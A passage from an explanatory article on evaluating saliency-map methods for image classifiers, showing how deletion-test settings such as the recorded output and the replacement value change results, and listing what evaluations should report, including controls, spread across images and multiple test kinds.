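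Even with a shared toolkit, users must choose what to measure, and two groups running the "same" deletion test may choose different settings. Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels and recorded the logit. Tomsett and colleagues removed about 10% and recorded the class probability, while Duan and colleagues removed up to at least 80% and recorded accuracy. Suppose a two-class network's logits are 10 and 0, and removing some pixels lowers the first to 6. The logit falls by 4, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, and the prediction doesn't change. The removed pixels therefore look very important if the test records the logit, nearly irrelevant if it records the probability, and completely irrelevant if it records accuracy.

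### What an evaluation should report

Gevaert and colleagues recommend choosing a control and running a small pilot study to select metrics. They then recommend discarding methods that fail weight randomisation, testing the rest against the control, and comparing the best ones in pairs. They call these guidelines exploratory. Together, the evidence from all these studies supports reporting at least the following:

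- The scores of several controls. Scattered random pixels are an easy control to beat in tests with retraining, so a random block of the same area should accompany them. An edge detector and a constant map like HalfCAM can reveal other weaknesses.

- The replacement value, with a separate ranking for each of at least two values.

- The number of features removed per step and in total. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, going from 20 to 100 pixels raised α from 0.29 to 0.48.

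- The output recorded (logit, probability or accuracy) and the class it belongs to (predicted or true).

- The spread across images, and how often one method beats another. On the ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had an average insertion area of 0.564, against 0.501 for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. The standard deviations were 0.23 and 0.24. With 5,000 images the difference between the averages is secure, but a doctor with one scan still can't tell from it which map to trust.

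- Results from more than one kind of test, without merging them into an average rank. A removal test, a weight-randomisation test and a test with planted features can each expose faults that the others miss. Deletion and insertion together count as one kind, since both rely on images with missing pixels.
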